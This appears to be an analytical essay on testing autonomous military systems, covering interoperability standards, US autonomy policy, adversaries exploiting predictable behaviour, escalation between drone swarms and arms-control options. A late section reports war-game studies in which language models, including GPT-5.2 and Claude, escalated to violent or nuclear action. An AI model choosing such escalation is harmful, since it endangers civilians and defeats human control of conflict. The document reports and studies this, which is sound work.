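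Recording a system's internal decisions helps testers judge situations they haven't tried. If an autonomous boat hit another boat because it never detected it, testers can expect trouble with other objects that are hard to see. If it detected the other boat but wrongly predicted that it would move away, they should worry about other stationary boats. However, a neural network may have no readable chain of reasoning to record, and companies may see recording instruments as a threat to their trade secrets. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, Bieber and colleagues, 2020), another IDA study, reports that proprietary restrictions had already turned several systems into black boxes for testers. It urges the Pentagon to obtain rights to the decision-making software when it buys a system.

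A runtime monitor avoids much of the state-space problem, but only for hazards someone has defined. If its fallback is to stop the boat, it can leave the boat stationary in the path of others, as the software fault did in California.

An assurance case sets out why people believe a system will cope with untested situations, though it doesn't reduce the number of them. Sparrow and colleagues point to explosives as a precedent. The military fields them after analysis has put the chance of a catastrophic failure below one in a million or one in 10 million, which no practical number of trials could demonstrate. Tate and Sparrow themselves identify a weakness in the comparison, which is that engineers can predict how a bridge will behave from its design but have no comparable theory for autonomous systems. The case for an autonomous boat therefore has to rest much more on expert judgement than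 the case for an explosive, which can rest on physics.

These proposals therefore do not refute the state-space argument. They can give an assessor better reasons for confidence, but only the monitor provides something close to a guarantee, and only for the hazards it covers.

### Testing a whole force

Under American doctrine, the services fight together, but they mostly test their systems separately. Porter and colleagues explain that separate testing worked because people made up for poor coordination between machines. A crew that meets an unfamiliar boat can slow down, call it on the radio or go around it. When software replaces the crew, much of that flexibility disappears. Porter and colleagues also predict that testing systems in pairs won't be enough, because unexpected behaviour in one pair can spread to a third system.

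Since nobody can test every combination of systems, one proposal is to draw a network in which each system is a point and each kind of interaction is a line. Testers would label each line with how likely the interaction is, how much it matters and how well the systems can adapt. They would then run fast, simplified simulations of the most important combinations, examine suspicious cases in more detailed simulations, and reserve live tests for the cases that matter most.

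For example, suppose a drone boat meets a crewed patrol boat on half of its missions and another maker's drone boat on one mission in ten. The patrol boat's crew resolve 95% of misunderstandings, while nobody resolves those between the two drones. If misunderstandings are equally common in both kinds of meeting, the meetings between drones produce four times as many unresolved misunderstandings and should be tested first. But "half" and "one in ten" are guesses about how the force will operate, so the unknown distribution is still a problem. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs an accurate network. They would start from experts' estimates and correct them as data come in.

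A regular joint exercise would supply some of that data. All sufficiently mature autonomous systems would take part, including those already in service, and each would record its own behaviour. Testers would leave the encounters unplanned and check afterwards whether their simulations reproduced what had happened. Like a small test pool for cars, such an exercise could reveal gross incompatibilities but not rule out rare failures. An odd event would be nearly impossible to diagnose in such a free-flowing exercise, so testers would have to recreate it under controlled conditions.

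The services also have to decide who tests and who pays for repairs. If an Air Force system makes an Army system misbehave, each service will want the other to fix the problem. Porter and colleagues recommend considering a central organisation for joint testing, partly to avoid duplication. If 20 programmes each tested their system with the other 19, they would run 380 pairwise tests, while a central office would need 190. When they wrote, the standard practice was to make each new system compatible with a list of older ones. They expected this to become practically impossible for systems that learn, and thought that changing the older system would sometimes be easier.

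### What a common interface proves

The US Air Force is developing semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) to fly alongside crewed ones, and it is trying to make mission software interchangeable between aircraft. Its Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) is a government-owned standard for connecting that software to CCA. By February 2026, software from Collins Aerospace and Shield AI was in semi-autonomous flight tests on General Atomics' YFQ-42 and Anduril's YFQ-44 (Edwards, 2026, *Air Force Integrates A-GRA Across Multiple CCA Platforms*). Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees fighter purchases, said that verifying the standard across several companies proves that the Air Force isn't locked into a single vendor.

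The flights are good evidence for that claim because they show that one company's software can control another company's aircraft. A reliable interface would also remove a safety risk if the unnamed source is right that poor communication between a boat and its outside software contributed to the California accidents.

Whether the aircraft then behave safely together is a separate question. The table shows what a successful interface test can and can't establish.

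| Question | Does an interface test answer it? |
|---|---|
| Does the software receive the aircraft's speed and position? | Yes |
| Does the aircraft carry out the software's commands? | Yes |
| Can two aircraft read each other's messages? | Only if the test includes messages between them |
| Will two aircraft turn into the same space? | No |
| Will the others keep clear if one aircraft drops out of formation? | No |

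Cars A and B in the one-lane example could share position and speed data without error and still block the road, because neither car's policy includes pulling aside.

A common interface also increases the number of combinations that may meet. Connecting five companies' software to five makers' aircraft could take 25 separate integrations without a common interface, but only ten adaptations with one, because each company adapts its product once. All 25 combinations of software and aircraft could then fly, and they could meet in 325 pairings, including pairings of two aircraft with the same combination. Even the two suppliers and two aircraft in the current tests allow four combinations and ten pairings.

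The Air Force could reduce the number of pairings it has to test by buying all its software from one supplier. However, Sparrow and colleagues warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly all at once. Using several suppliers makes shared failures less likely but leaves more pairings to test.

### One operator for many vehicles

The Pentagon is also developing the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software that would let one operator direct a mixed fleet, including vehicles that were never designed to work together. The Defense Innovation Unit opened a competition for it in January 2026, with awards of up to $100 million. Companies compete in increasingly difficult rounds that include live tests. ExecutiveGov reported in November that evaluators were considering whether each entry reduced the operator's workload and could integrate different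 vehicles. The department plans to publish the results when the competition ends.

Like the CoSafe roadside unit, the orchestrator could decide who goes first for all the vehicles. But an orchestrator that only hands out tasks might send two boats through the same channel from opposite ends and leave them to work out which goes first. A competition that judges workload and integration wouldn't necessarily reveal this problem. Evaluators would also need to count how often vehicles collide, block one another or abandon a task because another vehicle is in the way.

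The operator may not notice such problems in time. If 20 vehicles each need ten seconds of attention every three minutes, the operator has 200 seconds of work every 180 seconds. Porter and colleagues point out that overloaded operators stop monitoring some tasks, while operators with too little to do become bored and inattentive. They recommend extreme scepticism when a developer proposes human oversight as a remedy for a system's deficiencies. The link to the operator can also fail, or an enemy can jam it, and each vehicle then has to fall back on its own policy.

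Officials from Project Agincourt, a Pentagon drone effort, speak for the orchestrator programme. In December 2026 the project's leaders set deadlines to firm up plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The command could take on the central testing that Porter and colleagues suggest.

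### Directive 3000.09 and retesting

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012. The revised version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions and calls for realistic testing during development and in operational conditions. According to a Department of Defense article, senior officials must also review an autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment, unless it meets specific exemptions.

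The directive aims to limit failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", which means using force against people or objects that the operators didn't mean to attack. FAS quotes the 2012 version's list of causes, which includes human error, malfunctions, coding errors and degraded communications. The two Patriot shootdowns were unintended engagements, but the collision in California was not, because neither boat used a weapon. A policy built around unintended engagements is therefore less useful for preventing friendly systems from colliding or blocking one another.

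Tate and Sparrow, writing in 2018, quote the retesting rules then in force. After a weapon's initial operational test, any change required new checks that its critical safety features still worked. The developer had to repeat earlier tests to see whether the change had broken anything (regression testing) and look for new operating states, each of which needed its own tests. The Pentagon's director of operational testing could also order a new operational test of the whole system.

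Those rules apply when the weapon itself changes, but Porter and colleagues warn that a weapon can also start to misbehave because another system has changed. If ten systems each receive one update a year, each system is retested for its own update but not for the other nine. A developer can follow the rules fully and still have no evidence about those nine changes.

 

A developer can follow the rules fully and still have no evidence about those nine changes.

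British practice handles this somewhat better on paper. Defence Standard 00-056 requires suppliers to provide a safety case for a given use in a given environment and to keep it up to date. A new type of friendly drone changes the environment, so the supplier should revisit the safety case even if its own product hasn't changed. But the supplier has to learn about the new drone, and needs access to it or a good model of it to produce useful evidence.

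On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update its 2023 directive within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes this as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. One aim, quoted in a U.S. Senate press release, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The update was still pending on 24 July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The deadline fell on 3 September, so a newer version may have replaced the 2023 text.

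Senator Ruben Gallego objected in a letter to the defence secretary within a week of the memorandum. Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing. He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian harm, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The letter is not evidence of a revision's actual effects. Annual reviews could also help by giving the Pentagon a regular opportunity to require retesting of a weapon when the systems it works with change.

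In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts that removed about half the staff of the Pentagon's operational test office, leaving fewer people to oversee joint trials. These trials are especially vulnerable to cuts and tighter schedules because each programme can complete its own required tests without them.

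## Military systems facing an adversary's systems

Two companies that supply the same navy can test their autonomous boats together before a war, but an enemy won't lend its boats for a trial and keeps their software secret. After learning how its opponent's boats behave, the enemy may rewrite its own software to exploit them, and it will look for situations the opponent never tested. The two sides also have no agreed message for settling who gives way, and each gains by misleading the other.

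This search for untested situations can turn a rare failure into a regular one. Suppose that encounters fall into types, that type $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of ordinary traffic, and that a boat fails in it with probability $q_i$. Then

$$\text{failure rate in ordinary traffic} = \sum_i p_i q_i, \qquad \text{failure rate against an enemy} \le \max_i q_i.$$

If the boat always fails in one of 10,000 equally common types of encounter and never in the others, it fails on average once in 10,000 ordinary encounters. An enemy that knows the weakness and can recreate that type of encounter can make the boat fail every time.

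### What remains of the earlier methods

Statistical evidence loses the most value against an adversary, because an enemy prefers encounters that don't resemble the trials. Three million clean encounters with friendly boats therefore put no useful bound on the failure rate in combat. A covering array still covers its listed conditions, which can include jamming or a lost position signal, but testers can't add the enemy's current software to the list and run it. A common standard works only if the other system complies with it, and an enemy that knew an aircraft's published avoidance logic could use it to steer the aircraft.

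Worst-case reachability is still somewhat useful if the proof relies on physical limits and not on good behaviour. Suppose a drone boat is lying still, and its operator needs 60 seconds to decide what to do about an approaching vessel. If no enemy boat can exceed 25 metres per second, one that is more than 1,500 metres away can't reach the drone boat in that time, whatever software the enemy uses. But the speed limit is an intelligence estimate and could be wrong. A boat that can do 30 metres per second would cover the 1,500 metres in 50 seconds. For a missile flying at 300 metres per second, the operator would need 18 kilometres of distance to have the same 60 seconds.

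A military can use a monitor to restrict its own weapons, for example by blocking them from firing outside a marked area. This works whatever the enemy does, as long as the weapon's position reading is accurate, so the enemy has a reason to send false navigation signals.

### One fault in a whole fleet

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) compares autonomous weapons with semi-autonomous ones, which wait for a person to approve each engagement. He compares them by how much damage a weapon could do between when it starts to fail and when a person can stop it. He assumes that both kinds work properly under most conditions.

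A rough formula captures his reasoning. If $N$ weapons share a fault, each carries $M$ missiles and fires $r$ of them per minute at wrong targets, and people need $T$ minutes to intervene, the number of wrong shots is

$$N \times \min(M,\ rT).$$

If 50 boats carry eight missiles each and every boat fires two wrong shots a minute, a three-minute delay in stopping them allows 300 wrong shots. After four minutes, the boats have fired all 400 missiles. If every shot needed approval, an alert crew might stop the firing after the first mistake.

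All 50 boats can fail together because they run the same program. Suppose each has a 1% chance of failing during an operation. If the failures are independent, the chance that five or more boats fail is about 1 in 7,000. If one shared condition triggers the fault in every boat, there is a 1% chance that all 50 fail. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, so reporting only the average would hide the difference.

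An enemy will look for that shared condition. Scharre lists hacking, false data and "behavioral hacking", or exploiting a system's predictable reactions. Car B in the one-lane example reverses whenever the other car advances, so an enemy could herd a boat with the same policy into a minefield by advancing on it.

Scharre's best evidence comes from systems with human operators. In 2003, a day after a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, an American F-16 pilot destroyed a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft. The exchange ended there. Scharre argues that a Patriot with no crew to halt it could have caused many more friendly-fire deaths. This is plausible, but it is a thought experiment, and he acknowledges that autonomous weapons generally didn't exist when he wrote.

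### Two forces that have never met

Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, apply similar reasoning to two opposing forces. They imagine a severe political crisis in which both sides have deployed swarms close to each other. The control software has a split second to react to signs of an attack, and a side that waits may lose its weapons. A glint of sunlight, a sudden manoeuvre or a malfunction could then start a fight neither government wanted.

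| Step | Support for it |
|---|---|
| Militaries delegate decisions to gain speed | Demonstrated for defences against missiles and mortar shells, forecast for attacking swarms |
| Opposing swarms wait close together in a crisis | Conjecture |
| Neither side can test the interaction beforehand | Well supported for the complete interaction, because each side hides its software |
| Sensors report an attack that isn't happening | Demonstrated by Cold War false alarms |
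| The software counter-attacks without approval | Conjecture, because it depends on what commanders choose |
| Each side's reaction provokes a stronger one | Demonstrated for trading programs, conjectured for weapons |
| The fighting spreads before people can stop it | Conjecture, with some support from a war game |

The counter-attack is the most doubtful step. Software doesn't have to return fire, and supporters of autonomous weapons argue that a machine with no instinct for self-preservation can wait longer than a frightened soldier. Whether commanders would program it to wait depends on whether they'd risk losing one cheap drone or the whole swarm.

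The claim about testing is stronger. Suppose side A answers each incoming shot with $g_A$ shots on average, and side B with $g_B$. After $n$ rounds of answer and counter-answer, one mistaken shot has grown to

$$(g_A\, g_B)^n$$

shots per round. If $g_A$ is 1.5 and $g_B$ is 0.5, their product is 0.75 and the exchange dies out. If $g_B$ is 0.8, the product is 1.2. At two seconds per round, the exchange would reach about 237 shots per round after a minute, if the weapons didn't run out first. Side A can measure its own 1.5 in trials, but the outcome depends on a number that only side B can measure.

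### What markets show

Altmann and Sauer cite markets as evidence that such runaway reactions happen. In April 2011, the pricing programs of two Amazon sellers raised the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million. Suppose one program always charges 99.8% of its rival's price, to be slightly cheaper, and the other always charges 127%. Each round then raises prices by almost 27%, and a $100 book passes $23.7 million in the 53rd round.

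The flash crash of 6 May 2010 did more harm, with the Dow Jones index of American shares losing nearly 10% of its value in minutes. According to Scharre's summary of the inquiry by US securities and futures regulators, an automated program started the crash by making a large sale in 20 minutes that would normally have taken several hours. The program based its selling speed on trading volume and ignored the price. High-frequency traders bought the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another, which increased the volume, so the program sold even faster.

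Other researchers dispute parts of this account and think several causes coincided. In 2015, American prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and a senior regulator held him significantly responsible for one of the conditions behind the crash. If that is right, the crash resulted partly from someone exploiting predictable programs, which makes it more relevant to war.

A circuit breaker halts trading when prices fall too fast. During the 2010 crash, the Chicago futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds, after which prices began to recover. Regulators later added breakers for individual shares. Altmann and Sauer are therefore partly right that circuit breakers stopped the crash, and Scharre is partly right that they were a later reform. The added breakers limit crashes but don't prevent them. More than 1,000 tripped on one day in August 2015.

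A financial exchange can halt trading because every order passes through it and its members have accepted its rules, and it can also cancel mistaken trades. Nobody has that power over two armies. Each side could build a circuit breaker into its own weapons, such as a rule that they stop after ten shots until a person approves more. In the formula above, a pause by side A sets $g_A$ to zero and ends an accidental exchange of fire. But if side B is attacking on purpose, the pause lets it keep firing without return fire, and side A may not have time to find out whether the attack is deliberate.

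### War games and simulations

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, an exploratory study RAND published in 2020, centers on a war game with autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players hadn't intended. This supports the last step of Altmann and Sauer's argument, but one game can't show how likely such escalation is. Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had to signal resolve, which suggests that the setting a tester approves in peacetime may not be the one used in a crisis.

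Burgess Laird, who contributed to the study, also argues in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020) that a state may slow its attacks to open the way for talks, and a weapon programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity might treat the lull as a chance to advance. The weapon would score highly for this on a test that measured only how well it fought.

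Researchers have used other games to study how useful the machines are. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020), in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, adapted a commercial tabletop game for two experiments with company-sized forces, changing its rules and combat statistics to represent remotely operated and fully autonomous vehicles. Such a game can compare designs, but it can't reveal a software interaction that nobody wrote into the rules. Garlauskas (2026), in *Aquatic Tiger*, reports on a game about long-range underwater drones in a conflict over Taiwan. The drones showed promise for surveillance, clearing mines and swarming attacks in narrow passages, but were vulnerable in the shallow Taiwan Strait.

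In some recent experiments, programs make decisions as national leaders but don't control weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2024 experiment in which five language models acted as military or foreign-policy decision-makers in a simulated world. All five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. A 2025 study of 12 newer models had similar results.

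*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) pitted language models against each other in simulated nuclear crises and scored their actions on a scale where 1,000 means strategic nuclear war. The median score of GPT-5.2's highest action was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline. Claude's median stayed around 850 in both conditions. GPT-5.2 reached 1,000 twice, both times because a simulated accident pushed its chosen action further up the scale. A tester who had seen only open-ended games would have greatly underestimated how far GPT-5.2 escalated under a deadline.

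War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* reports a different result from another set of games. The models took opportunities to de-escalate in the first two rounds of tests, when they set their own agendas. They began using nuclear weapons only when the designers told one side to resolve the dispute on its own terms. The rate of escalation therefore depends heavily on the instructions. None of these rates would apply to drone swarms, whose software has different goals and much less time to decide.

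### Four replies

The simplest remedy is to require human approval for each attack. Scharre's favourite example of human judgement is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a computer's warning of five American missiles to be false because he expected a real first strike to be larger. But the Patriot crews of 2003 also had the final say, and they trusted the computer. Approval also takes time. One person who needs ten seconds per target would take about 17 minutes to approve 100 attacks, which may be too long for a side under attack from a swarm.

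Commanders can also limit where and for how long a weapon operates. A drone that flies at 30 metres per second and shuts down after ten minutes can't travel more than 18 kilometres, however badly its software fails. Scharre thinks that with tight enough limits, militaries could already use autonomous weapons lawfully in some places without civilians, such as under the sea. These limits reduce the damage from a failure, but they can't prevent an encounter between two forces that enter the same area to fight.

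A red team, a group that plays the enemy in trials, could use intelligence to build a stand-in for the enemy's software. Testing against it can reveal failures but can't rule them out, because even an imitation of a commercial rival's software soon stops matching the original, and an enemy can behave differently in war than in peacetime exercises. Testers should build many different stand-ins, including some designed with knowledge of the tested system's weaknesses.

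The last objection to requiring certification is that human forces also go to war against opponents they have never met, and nobody expects a certificate for the outcome. This is a fair objection to demanding proof that an autonomous weapon will never escalate a conflict. The comparison is strongest for slow weapons in small numbers and weakest for large swarms that share one program, because a thousand soldiers don't all make the same mistake in the same second, and their officers usually have time to notice that something is wrong.

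Governments may also choose to limit their use of autonomous weapons. Harvard's Belfer Center expects American leaders to do so during a Chinese blockade of Taiwan because of the risk of escalation. Altmann and Sauer doubt that such restraint would last. They quote a senior Pentagon official who said in 2016 that the United States might have to reconsider if a competitor delegated more authority to machines.

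### Agreements between opponents

Opponents can agree on conduct even when they won't share software. In the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised that their navies would not simulate attacks on each other's ships. A similar agreement could require autonomous boats to stay 2 kilometres from the other side's vessels in peacetime. Each side could check the distance by radar and test its own boats against the rule without knowing how the other side's boats work. The rule would help most in a crisis and little once a war had begun.

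Altmann and Sauer consider an agreement among the leading powers to limit or rule out encounters between autonomous weapons, especially swarms, and to bar attacks on targets such as nuclear weapons. They think states would refuse to give up that much military capability, and they prefer a ban on autonomous weapons. A ban is harder to verify, since an autonomous drone and a remotely controlled one can look identical and the software can be changed in minutes. They suggest that weapons store secure records of the data passing between machine and operator, which inspectors could examine after a suspected violation.

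*Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* proposes smaller steps. States could agree on definitions, describe how they test weapons, and exchange methods for confining a weapon to set limits and shutting it down safely. Sharing those methods might make an enemy's weapons more effective, but it might also prevent those weapons from starting a war by accident.

The main UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. On 21 November 2026, after a conference in Geneva, the parties gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the group will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding.

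Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* ("Killer robots are already here") describes Russia as leading the opposition and the United States as reluctant to accept a binding treaty but willing to look for a compromise. China said it supported or was open to a new protocol.

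A News reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons. Negotiators would have to decide whether "unpredictable" covers a swarm that behaves consistently in every trial but has never met an enemy's swarm. The treaty might ban most autonomous weapons meant to fight each other if the word covers that case, but would otherwise leave out the danger that Altmann and Sauer describe.

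### What a legal review can certify

Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. A reviewer can answer this for stated conditions. They might approve an autonomous boat for attacks on warships in a marked area with no civilian vessels, for up to 30 minutes, with an operator able to recall it. Testers can measure how often the boat mistakes a fishing vessel for a warship, including when they jam it or send it false signals.

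The reviewer can't certify what will happen when the boat meets an enemy's autonomous boats. A legal review also doesn't address the escalation that worries Altmann and Sauer. Two swarms could turn a crisis into a war through a series of attacks on military targets, each lawful under the rules for conducting hostilities. Altmann and Sauer add that only a few states carry out these reviews, and none has to share the results.

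An approval can also become outdated without anyone noticing. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* recommends repeating some tests whenever a weapon enters a new operating environment. An enemy's software update changes the environment, but the enemy won't announce it. A cautious reviewer could therefore attach conditions that don't depend on knowing the enemy's software, such as limits on range, running time and the number of shots before a person must approve more. The reviewer could also require commanders to withdraw the weapon if the enemy's machines behave in ways that no trial included.
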